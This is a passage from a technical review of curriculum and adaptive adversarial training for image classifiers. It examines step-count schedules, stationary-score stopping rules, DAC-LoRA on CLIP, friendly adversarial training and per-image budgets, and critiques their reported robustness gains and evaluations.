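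The same failure can occur without lessons. When Cai and colleagues repeated standard training on SVHN with another architecture, DenseNet-161, the network had 88% accuracy under PGD-10, the attack used in training, but only 9% under PGD-50 and 5% under PGD-100. They then selected the checkpoint with the best worst-case accuracy on validation images. It had 40% to 50% accuracy under every PGD attack of three or more steps, and 40.38% under the full set of attacks.

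Accuracy under the training attack was therefore a poor guide to which version to keep. The lesson rule relies on the same kind of evidence, because it restores the epoch that did best against attacks of up to the current length, without testing longer attacks.

### How much of the headline gain is real

Quantisation added 63 points to the accuracy of the network with lessons and mixing, but less than one point to the standard network's. On SVHN, a ResNet-50 trained with lessons alone scored 0.00% without quantisation and 62.39% with it.

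Cai and colleagues attribute the improvement to the smaller number of possible inputs. But with a budget of 8/255, a colour value can typically still reach two of the 16 levels. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so up to about 2^3072 different inputs remain. That is about as many as the corners of the original set of allowed perturbations, and far too many to learn one by one.

Rounding also interferes with gradient-based attacks. The rounded value stays constant as a pixel changes slightly, then jumps to the next level, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The gradient therefore doesn't show how to change the pixel unless the attacker ignores the rounding when computing it. This can cause gradient masking, and Cai and colleagues note that other researchers had already broken quantisation when it was the only defence.

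Sitawarin, Chakraborty and Wagner (2021), in *SAT*, found gradient masking in the complete method and left it out of their comparisons, partly because the rounding made it hard to evaluate fairly. They mention this only in a footnote and give no figures, so the size of the overestimate is unknown, but it is probably large. The TRADES network that Croce and Hein tested two years later, one of the stronger defences of its time, kept only 53.1% accuracy under AutoAttack.

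Wang, Liu and colleagues later trained CIFAR-10 networks with the lesson rule and with standard adversarial training, and found that the lesson rule gave no gain in robustness. Under AutoAttack, accuracy was 34.61% with the lesson rule and 35.70% with standard training. Under 100 PGD steps and a slightly larger budget of 10/255, it was 29.20% with the lesson rule and 32.02% with standard training. The lesson rule did improve clean accuracy, from 71.03% to 73.02%.

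Wang, Liu and colleagues don't mention mixing or quantisation in describing the method, so they presumably tested the lessons alone. The difference under AutoAttack is small, and their figures for standard training vary by about half a point between comparisons. But the difference is in the same direction as in the 2018 results, where lessons alone lowered accuracy by 4.3 points.

There is also a theoretical argument for curricula. Shi and Liu (2024), in *A Closer Look at Curriculum Adversarial Training*, derive an upper limit on a trained network's expected adversarial loss. Leaving out the terms for the complexity of the network and the size of the dataset, it has the form

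$$\text{adversarial loss}\ \lesssim\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\hat{\ell}_t\;+\;O\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} t\,\Delta_{t-1,t}\right)$$

Here T is the number of training iterations, and $\hat{\ell}_t$ is the updated network's average loss on the adversarial examples from iteration t. $\Delta_{t-1,t}$ measures how far the examples move from one iteration to the next. The factor t gives later changes more weight than earlier ones.

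Gradual change keeps the second sum small, which could favour a curriculum. However, the derivation assumes that the attack reaches the inner maximum in every iteration, while the early stages of the curriculum use intentionally weak attacks that stop short of it. Lowering the upper bound also doesn't guarantee a lower loss.

### Does an extra step make a stronger example?

The two-pixel classifier shows that it may not. These are the losses that Cai and colleagues' version of PGD reaches from the image (0.5, 0.5) with a budget of 0.1:

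| Steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.598 | 0.744 | 0.798 | 0.784 | 0.776 | 0.798 | 0.814 |

Five steps produce a weaker example than three, again because the gradient for the second pixel changes sign partway through the attack. With three steps, the attack brightens the second pixel once and darkens it twice. With five, it brightens the pixel twice and darkens it three times, so the pixel ends up less dark.

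Because the steps add up to exactly ε, the attack can't make up for a move in the wrong direction, and its loss stays below 0.83 however many steps it takes. PGD reaches the highest loss in the budget, 0.913, in four steps of 0.06. The step size can therefore matter more than the number of steps.

Wang and colleagues, who introduced the stationary condition, make a similar objection. They call the link between steps and strength unreliable because extra steps may overshoot a good example and end at a worse one. At epochs 60, 90 and 120 of a curriculum run on CIFAR-10, they also found that examples made with the same number of steps had widely different stationary scores, so a single lesson contained both well-converged and poorly converged ones.

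Some of that spread may come from differences in the steepness of the loss, which also affects the score. The scores still fell as the curriculum added steps, so later examples were better converged on average. Step count therefore seems to work as a rough control for a whole batch, but not for individual images.

The number of attack steps is only a rough control on the difficulty of training, and it stops working once the loss levels off. Going from 30 steps to 31, for example, would make almost no difference. This is why Croce and Hein call it misleading to judge an attack by its number of iterations.

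The main advantage of step count is convenience, since it needs no extra computation during the attack and works for any norm. Some evidence suggests that it also tracks a network's progress. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* stopped PGD at, or shortly after, the first step that fooled the network. The average number of steps rose during training, with small jumps when the learning rate (the size of the parameter updates) dropped. A schedule that adds steps may therefore be partly just keeping the difficulty constant as the network improves.

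The same paper objects that step-count schedules also lack a principled rule for when to increase the difficulty. The objection is a little unfair to Cai and colleagues, whose validation rule decides when each lesson ends. But they still had to choose the 10-epoch wait and the maximum number of steps, and the rule can't detect a network that fails against longer attacks.

A deeper problem is that step count describes the attack, not the example. Sitawarin and colleagues write most strength schedules as a search for the highest loss under an extra limit, such as a maximum perturbation or a minimum stationary score. They could not write the number of steps in this form, because it cannot be determined from a finished example.

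## How does a schedule driven by the stationary condition work?

The first-order stationary condition is a property of the finished example, unlike the number of attack steps, so a schedule can set a target score and give each image as many steps as it needs to reach it. Wang and colleagues built such a schedule in their 2019 paper on the condition and called it Dynamic Adversarial Training. Under the attacks they used, it made networks up to a few points more robust than standard adversarial training did. Their experiments don't show how much of that gain came from the score itself.

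### The trial that motivated it

The schedule grew out of an experiment on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues took a standard recipe, 120 epochs of PGD-10 with a step size of a quarter of the budget, and replaced PGD with FGSM for the first 20 epochs. The resulting network was more robust, and PGD-10 converged better on it late in training, when the density of scores between 0 and 0.1 rose from less than 30% to more than 35%.

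Wang and colleagues concluded that strong examples are unnecessary early in training and may even do harm. That is reasonable, but FGSM differs from PGD in more than strength. FGSM's single step moves almost every pixel to the edge of the budget, whereas PGD can leave many pixels short of it, so the early FGSM examples were probably larger changes in less effective directions. They also report no repeated runs, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to chance.

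### The stopping rule

Dynamic Adversarial Training sets a threshold for the score in each epoch t:

$$c_t=\max\left(c_{\max}-t\cdot\frac{c_{\max}}{T'},\ 0\right)$$

The threshold starts at $c_{\max}$, falls linearly to zero at epoch T′, shortly before training ends, and stays there. For CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues chose $c_{\max}$ = 0.5 and T′ = 100 in a 120-epoch run, so the threshold at epoch 50 is 0.5 − 50 × 0.5/100 = 0.25. They suggest estimating $c_{\max}$ from the average score of a batch of weak examples, such as FGSM examples, and describe the linear schedule as one simple choice that worked.

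The attack is ordinary PGD with a random start and at most 10 steps. After each step, the algorithm scores every example in the batch. It stops updating examples that have reached the threshold and takes another step on the others. The network then trains on the resulting batch.

Suppose the two-pixel classifier stayed the same throughout training. Starting from (0.5, 0.5) without a random start, with a budget of 0.1 and steps of 0.06, the rule would produce these examples:

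| Epochs | Threshold | Steps taken | Final score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 73 | 0.500 to 0.135 | 1 | 0.134 | 0.624 |
| 74 to 86 | 0.130 to 0.070 | 3 | 0.068 | 0.843 |
| 87 to 119 | 0.065 to 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.913 |

No epoch uses the two-step example. The score rises from 0.134 to 0.157 at the second step, so any threshold low enough for the attack to continue after the first step also makes it continue after the second.

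The image (0.9, 0.1), deep inside class A, scores 0.0017 after one step. The threshold is still 0.005 at epoch 99, so this image would get a single step in each of the first 100 epochs. The rule thus gives more steps to images where the loss is steep. Stopping early makes sense if the network classifies the image correctly by a wide margin throughout the budget, but the rule would also stop early when a vanishing gradient keeps the attack from finding a damaging example.

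Wang and colleagues describe the threshold as a minimum for the examples' score in each epoch, and therefore a maximum for their strength. One step can carry an example well past the threshold, as at epoch 74 in the table, so it isn't a strict limit. But late in training, many attacks run out of steps before they reach it.

At a threshold of zero, an attack stops early only if its score is exactly zero, which must be rare with 3,072 pixel values. From epoch 100, the method is therefore almost identical to standard adversarial training with PGD-10. In the first 100 epochs, it differs by letting attacks stop earlier. For a given network, it never produces better-converged examples than PGD-10 can.

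The published algorithm contains a misprint. It multiplies each step by a mask V, which should be 1 for examples that continue and 0 for examples that stop. According to the comment beside the update, an entry becomes 0 when the score is smaller than $c_t$, but the formula sets it to 1 when $c(x^k)\le c_t$. The correct condition for continuing is $c(x^k)>c_t$. As printed, the algorithm would freeze the poorly converged examples and keep improving the well-converged ones. From epoch 100, nearly every attack would end after a single step of a quarter of the budget, and training would finish on some of its weakest examples.

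### The convergence theorem

Wang and colleagues also prove a convergence result for the whole min-max problem. Suppose that every training example has a score of at most δ, and that the learning rate has a suitable fixed value. After T parameter updates,

$$\frac1T\sum_{t<T}\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla L_S(\theta^t)\|_2^2\ \le\ 4\sigma\,(L\Delta/T)^{1/2}+2\delta\,L_{\theta x}^2/\mu$$

Here $L_S$ is the worst-case loss averaged over the training images, and the gradient is with respect to the parameters. The left side is the average squared size of this gradient during training. If it is small, the parameters were near stationary points of the worst-case loss for much of training, though the loss at those points need not be low.

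The first term on the right is the usual contribution from training on random batches. It contains the noise level σ, the gap Δ between the initial worst-case loss and its lowest possible value, and a constant L that limits how fast the gradient of $L_S$ can change. Quadrupling the number of updates halves this term.

More training doesn't reduce the second term, which comes from the attack's failure to reach the maximum. If the loss is strongly concave with constant μ, each training example lies within √(δ/μ) of its true maximiser. The constant $L_{\theta x}$ limits how much the parameter gradient changes as the input moves, so the network's training gradient is wrong by at most $L_{\theta x}\sqrt{\delta/\mu}$. Squaring this error gives a term proportional to the tolerance δ. A flatter peak (a smaller μ) makes the term larger, because a low-scoring example can then be further from the maximum.

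The theorem bounds the harm that weak examples can do, but it gives no reason to start with them. If the tolerance δ changes during training, the same proof works with δ replaced by its average over all updates. For the CIFAR-10 schedule, that average would be 0.21, even if every example met its threshold. Keeping δ close to zero from the start would give a better bound, so the case for starting with weak examples has to come from experiments.

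The algorithm doesn't guarantee a small δ either, because it ends each attack after 10 steps regardless of the score. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts note that when the loss isn't concave, Frank-Wolfe needs at most on the order of 1/δ² steps to find a point with a score below δ. By this bound, a score ten times lower could take a hundred times as many steps. Frank-Wolfe has a faster rate for some kinds of budget, but not for L-infinity. PGD is a different method and may need fewer steps, but 10 is a small number by this standard.

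### Is the loss strongly concave?

The constant μ exists only if the loss is strongly concave in the input everywhere within the perturbation budget, but a ReLU network's loss is convex in the input within each linear region. Yao, Gholami and colleagues proved this convexity in *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (2018), a year before Dynamic Adversarial Training appeared. Singla, Wallace and colleagues then derived an exact formula for the curvature in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019).

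The argument is short. Within one on-off pattern of its ReLU units, a network's output scores are linear in the input. Let $s_i$ be the rate at which the score of class i changes as the input moves in some direction, and $p_i$ the probability that the network gives to class i. The second derivative of the cross-entropy in that direction is

$$\sum_i p_i s_i^2-\Big(\sum_i p_i s_i\Big)^2$$

This is the variance of the rates $s_i$, weighted by the probabilities, and a variance can't be negative. With two classes, probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and rates of −1 and 2, the variance is 1.9 − 0.01 = 1.89. Strong concavity would require a value of −μ or lower.

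The loss has no curvature in most input directions. Yao and colleagues showed that its matrix of second derivatives has a rank roughly equal to the number of classes. CIFAR-10 has 10 classes and 3,072 pixel values per image, so the loss has no curvature in about 3,062 independent directions.

The theorem's assumption must hold for every pair of points within the budget, but it fails for two points in the same linear region. The loss can still bend downwards at the kinks where two regions meet, so it may look roughly concave over a whole budget. The assumption also implies a single maximum per image, whereas Mądry and colleagues found many separate maxima of similar height.

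Wang and colleagues justify the assumption by citing work on distributional robustness by Sinha and colleagues, who subtract a penalty for moving away from the original image. A large enough penalty can make a smooth objective concave. Singla and colleagues do the same with a quadratic approximation of the loss, which becomes concave if the coefficient on the squared length of the perturbation is more than half the largest curvature. Dynamic Adversarial Training has a fixed budget and no such penalty, so the justification doesn't apply to it.

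The theorem is best read as a result about an idealised problem. Its main qualitative conclusion, that poor examples late in training limit how well the network can solve the min-max problem, may still hold for real networks, but practitioners can't use its constants to choose a threshold.

### The original results

Wang and colleagues compared their method with standard adversarial training and with the step-count curriculum of Cai and colleagues, using an 8-layer convolutional network and a much larger WideResNet. The table shows accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent, with a budget of 8/255. The Carlini-Wagner column shows accuracy against 30 PGD steps on the loss from the Carlini-Wagner attack.

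| Network | Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD-20 | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-layer | Standard | 66.31 | 48.65 | 40.02 | 36.33 |
| 8-layer | Step-count curriculum | 72.40 | 50.47 | 40.12 | 35.77 |
| 8-layer | Dynamic | 72.17 | 52.81 | 42.40 | 37.26 |
| WideResNet | Standard | 87.30 | 56.10 | 45.80 | 46.80 |
| WideResNet | Step-count curriculum | 77.43 | 57.17 | 46.06 | 42.28 |
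| WideResNet | Dynamic | 85.03 | 63.53 | 48.70 | 47.27 |

Dynamic training did best under every attack, but its advantage over standard training was smaller against stronger attacks. On the WideResNet, the advantage was 7.4 percentage points under FGSM, 2.9 under PGD-20 and 0.5 under the Carlini-Wagner attack. On the 8-layer network, it was 4.2, 2.4 and 0.9 points. This suggests that part of the gain depends on the attack. AutoAttack would have been a better test, but it did not yet exist. On MNIST, the gain under PGD-20 was 0.65 points.

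Another weakness of the WideResNet comparison is that its figures for standard training are those Mądry and colleagues published in 2017, so Wang and colleagues apparently didn't retrain that network. Small differences in code or training could account for some of the 2.9 points. The 8-layer comparison is more reliable because the standard and dynamic networks used the same attack settings and learning rates.

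Wang and colleagues present transferred attacks as further evidence. They tested the 8-layer networks on PGD-20 examples made against a separate ResNet-50. Accuracy was 65.60% with standard training and 72.02% with dynamic training, a gain of over six points. But both figures are almost the same as the networks' clean accuracies, so the transferred examples barely reduced accuracy. Under transferred Carlini-Wagner examples, the dynamic network scored 72.85%, slightly above its accuracy on unaltered images. The six-point gain mostly reflects better clean accuracy, a real benefit of the schedule on this network but not a gain in robustness.

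### What the comparison leaves open

The FGSM trial is the obvious baseline for the full method. If 20 epochs of FGSM already improve a network, the score is worth using only if it improves the network further. Wang and colleagues report the two results separately and never compare them directly. They also did not train a network with the same average number of steps per epoch but no scoring, or one given the same mixture of weak and strong examples in random order.

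The step-count curriculum is the closest thing to a control, and dynamic training beat it by 2.3 points under PGD-20 on the 8-layer network. However, the two methods differ in more than how they measure strength. Wang and colleagues set up the curriculum as its inventors had described, so it trained without adversarial examples in its early epochs, whereas dynamic training applies at least one attack step to every example.

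They also point to the scores at the end of training. The density of well-converged examples was over 40% for dynamic training, over 30% for the curriculum and under 30% for standard training, which matches the order of robustness under PGD-20. But in its last 20 epochs, dynamic training uses practically the same PGD-10 attack as standard training, so the difference in their scores must come mainly from the networks. Early weak examples may have led to a network with a smoother or flatter loss, on which the same attack gets lower scores. Such an effect isn't evidence that the schedule improved the final training examples by controlling them more precisely.

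The schedule's timing may also matter. On CIFAR-10, the threshold reached zero at epoch 100, when the learning rate also fell to a tenth of its previous value. Training therefore reached full-strength examples just as the updates became much smaller. No experiment separates the effects of these two changes.

One result fits the idea that weak early examples help. When Wang and colleagues trained and tested with smaller budgets, the gain from the schedule tended to shrink as the budget fell towards 2/255. They suggest that the inner maximisation becomes more concave in a smaller region, but the curvature of ReLU networks makes it a better explanation that the loss becomes closer to linear. FGSM is then nearly exact, so weak and strong attacks produce similar examples and a schedule has little to vary.

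### DAC-LoRA

In 2025, Umrajkar applied the same stopping rule to CLIP. This image-text model can classify an image by comparing it with written class names, and users often adapt it to a new task with a handful of labelled images. Umrajkar did this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix W and trains a small correction:

$$h=Wx+\gamma BAx$$

A and B are thin matrices, and γ scales their effect. If W is 1,000 by 1,000, it has a million weights, but at rank 4, A and B together have only 8,000.

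DAC-LoRA (DAC stands for dynamic adversarial curriculum) makes PGD examples for the adapted model and stops each attack when its score falls below a threshold. The threshold decreases linearly from 0.1. The training loss is the cross-entropy on the adversarial example plus a term, similar to the one in TRADES, that penalises differences between CLIP's internal representations of the original and altered images.

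Umrajkar tested the method on Caltech101 (photographs of objects), DTD (textures), Oxford Pets and UCF101 (human actions), with four training images per class. The baselines were LoRA on unaltered images and LoRA with a PGD attack of fixed strength. For ViT-B/16, the larger of two versions of CLIP, the accuracies in per cent were:

| Dataset | Unaltered images: PGD-20 / clean | Fixed PGD: PGD-20 / clean | DAC-LoRA: PGD-20 / clean |
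|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 29.19 / 95.16 | 61.01 / 82.60 | 72.86 / 94.20 |
| DTD | 6.68 / 63.73 | 19.50 / 37.59 | 31.44 / 55.20 |
| Oxford Pets | 10.08 / 80.99 | 3.24 / 4.80 | 44.45 / 81.98 |
| UCF101 | 4.00 / 80.44 | 1.14 / 1.14 | 37.75 / 71.85 |

The gain over fixed PGD is about 12 points on Caltech101 and DTD, 41 on Oxford Pets and 37 on UCF101. But the baseline had collapsed on the last two datasets. UCF101 has 101 classes, so random guessing would score about 1%. The smaller version of CLIP failed on the same two datasets.

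Umrajkar takes the collapse as a sign that the curriculum is crucial for stable training. CLIP starts with very little robustness, so full-strength examples could plausibly cause a high loss and large, disruptive updates from the first iteration. Weaker examples would make these early updates smaller, although a lower or slowly rising learning rate might do the same.

### Was the baseline a fair one?

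The comparison with the fixed-PGD baseline would isolate the effect of the schedule only if the baseline used the same loss, budget and learning rate as DAC-LoRA. Umrajkar describes the baseline only as naive fine-tuning with a fixed-strength attack and doesn't say whether it included the similarity term. That term could stabilise training by itself, because it ties the altered images to representations that already work. The paper also reports no attempt to tune the baseline after it collapsed.

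Other evidence suggests that fixed-strength attacks need not ruin fine-tuning. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) compares FGSM with PGD-7 for adapting pretrained models, each at a fixed strength. When the whole model was fine-tuned, FGSM's best robust accuracy was within about one point of PGD's for budgets of 2, 4 and 8, and 3.2 points lower for a budget of 12. Both attacks failed at 24. These results may not carry over to LoRA on CLIP, but they suggest that an unsuitable setting is a likely cause when a baseline drops to chance. They also suggest that a strength schedule would add little to fine-tuning at moderate budgets, where even FGSM, the weaker attack, does nearly as well as PGD.

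The budget is unclear too. According to Umrajkar's description, the main comparison used 2/255 for training DAC-LoRA and 8/255 for testing all the models. But the robust accuracies of DAC-LoRA match, to the last digit, those that the supplement lists for training and testing at 2/255. For 8/255, the supplement gives these lower figures for the same version of CLIP:

| Dataset | Four images per class, 2/255 | Four images per class, 8/255 | Sixteen images per class, 8/255 |
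|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 72.86 | 65.27 | 60.77 |
| DTD | 31.44 | 22.93 | 22.46 |
| Oxford Pets | 44.45 | 27.45 | 21.50 |
| UCF101 | 37.75 | 26.38 | 26.20 |

The main results are therefore probably for the smaller budget. If the baseline was trained or tested at 8/255, the comparison would be very unfair. The supplement also reports only one clean accuracy for each pair of budgets, although training with different budgets should produce different models.

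In seven of eight cases across both versions of CLIP, robust accuracy at the larger budget, 8/255, was lower with sixteen training images per class than with four. This may be because all runs had 500 updates, so the models saw each image less often in the larger sets.

The tests used only PGD, the same attack used in training. Umrajkar calls the work a proof of concept and doesn't claim that it is the best defence available. It shows that the stopping rule can run inside LoRA training without ruining the model, but the size of its advantage over fixed-strength training remains unknown.

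### Extending the rule to other attacks

Umrajkar also proposes a general version for any iterative attack with an adjustable strength, such as its number of steps. It runs the attack at the lowest strength, scores the result, and repeats the attack at a higher strength until the score falls below the threshold. As written, each attempt restarts from the original image. If strength is the number of PGD steps, reaching ten steps takes 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 steps in total, whereas the original rule takes ten. Umrajkar tested only the PGD version.

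Hou and colleagues use a similar falling threshold in adversarial training, but without the score. Their threshold controls how much of the network an attack recomputes at each step. They found that a constant threshold was highly sensitive to the value chosen, while one that decayed exponentially controlled the attack's precision more steadily. This modestly supports changing precision gradually, whether or not the stationary condition is the right way to measure it.

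## Which other signals can decide how strong a training example should be?

The stationary score is only one of the signals that can tell an attack when to stop. An attack can also stop when the network first makes a mistake, when it becomes confident in a wrong answer, or when the loss reaches a set value. In 2021, Sitawarin and colleagues put most of these rules into one form:

$$\ell_{\psi}(x,\lambda)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \ell(x+\delta)\quad\text{such that}\quad \psi(x+\delta)\le\lambda$$

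Here δ is the perturbation, ψ is a measure of difficulty, and λ is a limit on ψ. The limit should rise during training and reach its maximum well before the end. After that it has no effect, and the problem is the ordinary inner maximisation. If ψ is the size of the perturbation, the result is PGD with a growing budget. The stationary-score schedule also fits this form, with ψ equal to minus the score and λ rising to zero.

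However, some methods of this form never raise λ. They keep the difficulty roughly constant relative to the current network, so most of their training examples do not reach the inner maximum, even in the last epoch.

### Stopping at the first mistake

*Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* introduced Friendly Adversarial Training in 2020. Standard adversarial training looks for the most damaging example in the budget. The friendly version looks for the least damaging one that still fools the network:

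$$\tilde x=\arg\min_{\|\tilde x-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \ell(f(\tilde x),y)\quad\text{such that}\quad \ell(f(\tilde x),y)-\min_{y'}\ell(f(\tilde x),y')\ \ge\ \rho$$

The constraint holds only if the network predicts a wrong class whose loss is at least ρ lower than the loss for the correct class y. If no example meets this constraint, the method uses the one with the highest loss.

The method runs PGD, checks the network's prediction after each step, and stops τ steps after the first mistake. For the two-pixel image (0.5, 0.5), with a budget of 0.1 and a step size of 0.06, the classifier makes its first mistake at the second step, where the loss is 0.744. Training would use this example if τ = 0. With τ = 1, the loss would be 0.843, and with τ = 2, the attack would reach the worst point within the budget, where the loss is 0.913.

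The paper justifies the objective with a bound on the adversarial risk, which is the probability that the budget around an input contains an error:

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\,\ell(f(X),Y)+\mathbb{E}\,\ell^*(f(X'),Y)$$

If the network misclassifies the altered input X′, ℓ* is ρ plus the lowest loss among such errors. If the network classifies it correctly, ℓ* is the highest loss. The bound holds because the risk counts every error as one, so a loss of at least one on any misclassified example is enough. It is therefore tighter than a bound that uses the highest loss everywhere. But a tighter bound doesn't show that training on friendly examples produces a more robust network. The basic version of the method also leaves out the bound's first term, the loss on unaltered images.

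### The problem of mixed classes

Friendly Adversarial Training is meant to avoid what the paper calls cross-over mixture. A strong attack can push an image far across the decision boundary, into the region where the network places ordinary images of another class. The network must then assign different labels to inputs it represents almost identically.

To show this, the researchers trained an 8-layer network on unaltered CIFAR-10 images of birds and deer and plotted the outputs of its seventh layer in two dimensions. The classes were clearly separate for unaltered images and heavily mixed for PGD-20 examples. They were much less mixed when PGD stopped as soon as the network misclassified the image.

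This is weak evidence of a problem with the images themselves. The researchers attacked a network that had no adversarial training, and a successful attack on such a network normally makes its internal representation of a bird resemble that of a deer. Adversarial training is supposed to change those representations.

The better evidence comes from training with large budgets. On a ResNet-18, standard adversarial training largely failed on CIFAR-10 when the training budget exceeded 0.06 (about 15/255), while the friendly version kept working. But at the largest training budgets, accuracy under a Carlini-Wagner attack fell while accuracy under PGD rose, so some of the apparent robustness was specific to PGD.

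For the main CIFAR-10 results, τ started at 0 and rose by one at epochs 50 and 90 of 120, so the attack never ran for all ten steps on images that fooled the network early. With a training budget of 8/255, a WideResNet had 89.34% clean accuracy and 46.13% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with the published 87.30% and 45.80% for standard training. Stopping early therefore mainly improved clean accuracy. Doubling the training budget made the network more robust, raising accuracy under PGD-20 to 49.86%, but lowered clean accuracy to 87.00%.

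The method also saves computation, because most attacks are short early in training. The time saved depends on whether the code removes images from the batch once their attacks finish.

### The probability gap

Counting steps after the first mistake is a crude way to control how wrong the network is. Sitawarin and colleagues measure this directly with the probability gap:

$$\psi_P(x)=\max_{j\ne y}f(x)_j-f(x)_y$$

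The probability gap is the network's probability for the most likely wrong class minus its probability for the correct one. It ranges from −1, for a confident correct answer, to 1, for a confident mistake. P-SAT stops each attack as soon as the gap exceeds a threshold λ, which rises from 0 to 1. At λ = 0, it stops at the first mistake, like the friendly method with τ = 0, and at λ = 1 it never stops early.

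For the two-pixel image, the values are:

| PGD steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.554 | 0.624 | 0.744 | 0.843 | 0.913 |
| Probability gap | −0.149 | −0.072 | 0.050 | 0.139 | 0.197 |

With λ = 0, the attack stops after two steps, and with λ = 0.1, it stops after three. One schedule raises λ steadily from 0 at epoch 30 to 1 at epoch 70. If the classifier stayed the same, this image would get the full attack from epoch 36, when λ reaches 0.15. The later part of the schedule affects only images on which an attack can cause a much more confident mistake.

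With two classes, the limit on the gap is also a limit on the loss. If p is the probability of the correct class, the gap is 1 − 2p, so

$$\psi_P\le\lambda\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p\ge\frac{1-\lambda}{2}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \ell\le-\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{2}$$

The loss is capped at 0.693 when λ = 0 and at 1.386 when λ = 0.5, and it has no cap when λ = 1. Sitawarin and colleagues argue that stopping the attack early solves the two-class problem exactly, because a longer attack can't improve the capped objective once the loss reaches its cap.

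The network trains on the example that triggers the stop, which already breaks the constraint, usually by a little. An attack that never reaches the cap can end at a poor local maximum, as ordinary PGD can. With more than two classes, the cap depends on the probabilities of the other classes, and stopping early is only an approximation.

### Curvature

The other method from the same paper, H-SAT, uses the curvature of the loss. Sitawarin and colleagues wanted a smoother loss surface during training, so they chose a measure that describes smoothness directly:

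$$\psi_H(x)=\big\|\nabla^2_\theta\,\ell(x;\theta)\big\|_{(2)}$$

One signal is the largest eigenvalue, in absolute value, of the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the network's parameters, not the pixels. A high value means that a small change to the parameters can change the gradient a lot.

Low curvature doesn't always mean that an example is easy. For logistic regression, the curvature is p(1 − p) times the squared length of the input, where p is again the probability of the correct class. The first factor behaves like this:

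| Margin | Probability of correct class | Loss | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.250 |
| −4 | 0.018 | 4.018 | 0.018 |

The examples with margins of 4 and −4 have the same curvature if their inputs have the same length, but the first is easy and the second is a confident mistake. A rule that keeps curvature low early in training can therefore admit some of the hardest examples along with the easy ones. In a deep network, the curvature has another term, which need not vanish for confident mistakes, so the problem may be milder.

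Computing the eigenvalue at every attack step would be too slow, so Sitawarin and colleagues estimate it from how the loss changes when the parameters move slightly along the gradient. On three networks, the rank correlation between the estimates and the exact values was between 0.61 and 0.65, which is enough for a rough ordering.

Because the estimates also vary a lot between models, H-SAT uses λ as a proportion instead of a fixed threshold. At each PGD step, it changes only the proportion λ of images with the lowest curvature. With λ = 0.8, the starting value in one schedule, that would be about 102 images in a batch of 128. H-SAT took about 50% more computation than standard training, whereas P-SAT was slightly faster. P-SAT also usually gave better results in the tests.

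### A separate budget for each image

Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, changed the budget instead of the stopping rule. They argue that the usual 8/255 is too large for ambiguous images and needlessly small for clear ones. If a slightly altered image of a bird can look like a deer, teaching the network to answer "bird" for every alteration within the budget will cause mistakes on real deer.

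Their method stores a budget $\epsilon_i$ for each training image and adjusts it in every epoch. It first attacks the image with budget $\epsilon_i+\gamma$, where γ is a small amount. If the network still classifies the image correctly, the larger budget becomes the target. Otherwise, the method tries the current budget, and if that attack also succeeds, the target is $\epsilon_i-\gamma$. The stored budget then moves part of the way towards the target.

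The two-pixel image (0.5, 0.5) has a minimum distance of 0.057. With γ = 0.01, a perfect attack and full moves to the target, its budget would settle at 0.05, because an attack at 0.06 succeeds. With the two-step version of PGD, which first succeeds at 0.075, the budget would settle at 0.07, and the network would appear to withstand that budget even though it makes errors within it. The image (0.9, 0.1), deep inside class A, has no error within 0.43, so its budget could grow to more than seven times the first image's minimum distance.

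Early in training, the network misclassifies most images, so the budgets would shrink quickly. Balaji and colleagues therefore used the same budget for all images during the first 10 epochs on CIFAR-10. For a ResNet-18, this warm-up raised accuracy under PGD-1000 from 38.08% to 41.16% and lowered clean accuracy from 89.62% to 87.26%. Standard adversarial training gave 42.36% accuracy under PGD-1000 and 83.20% clean accuracy.

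The method raised clean accuracy by four points and lowered robustness by about one point. On a WideResNet, accuracy under PGD-1000 rose from 44.84% to 46.54%, but accuracy on examples transferred from another network fell from 62.77% to 58.20%. This fall could be an early sign of gradient masking, although the two tests weren't identical, because each method faced examples from its own separately trained network. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, clean accuracy rose from 50.99% to 62.71%, but accuracy at the large budget of 16/255 fell from 35.82% to 22.72%.

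*CAT* (Customized Adversarial Training; Cheng, Lei and colleagues, 2020) simplified the rule. Each image's budget starts at zero and grows by η = 0.005 whenever the attack fails, up to a maximum of 8/255. If the attack succeeds, the budget stays the same. If every attack on an image fails, its budget reaches the maximum in the seventh epoch. The attack that tests the budget also supplies the training example, so the rule adds almost no computation. But budgets never shrink, so an image's budget can become too large if the network later gets worse on that image.

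Cheng and colleagues also soften the label as the budget grows:

$$\tilde y_i=(1-c\,\epsilon_i)\,y_i+c\,\epsilon_i\,u$$

Here $y_i$ puts all the probability on the correct class, and u is a random set of class probabilities. With their choice of c = 10, the random part has a weight of 0.31 at the maximum budget, and the correct class gets an average probability of about 0.72. They reason that a good classifier should be unsure about an image that an attack has moved to the decision boundary.

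In their ablation, combining individual budgets with soft labels improved robust accuracy substantially, but neither helped much alone. A WideResNet trained with both had 93.48% clean accuracy and 73.38% accuracy under PGD-20, far above any other method they listed. The same network's accuracy fell to 61.88% under a Carlini-Wagner attack, which should have raised doubts about the PGD-20 result. Sitawarin and colleagues later measured only 34.78% under AutoAttack on a network trained with this method, and they suspect that the soft labels cause gradient masking.

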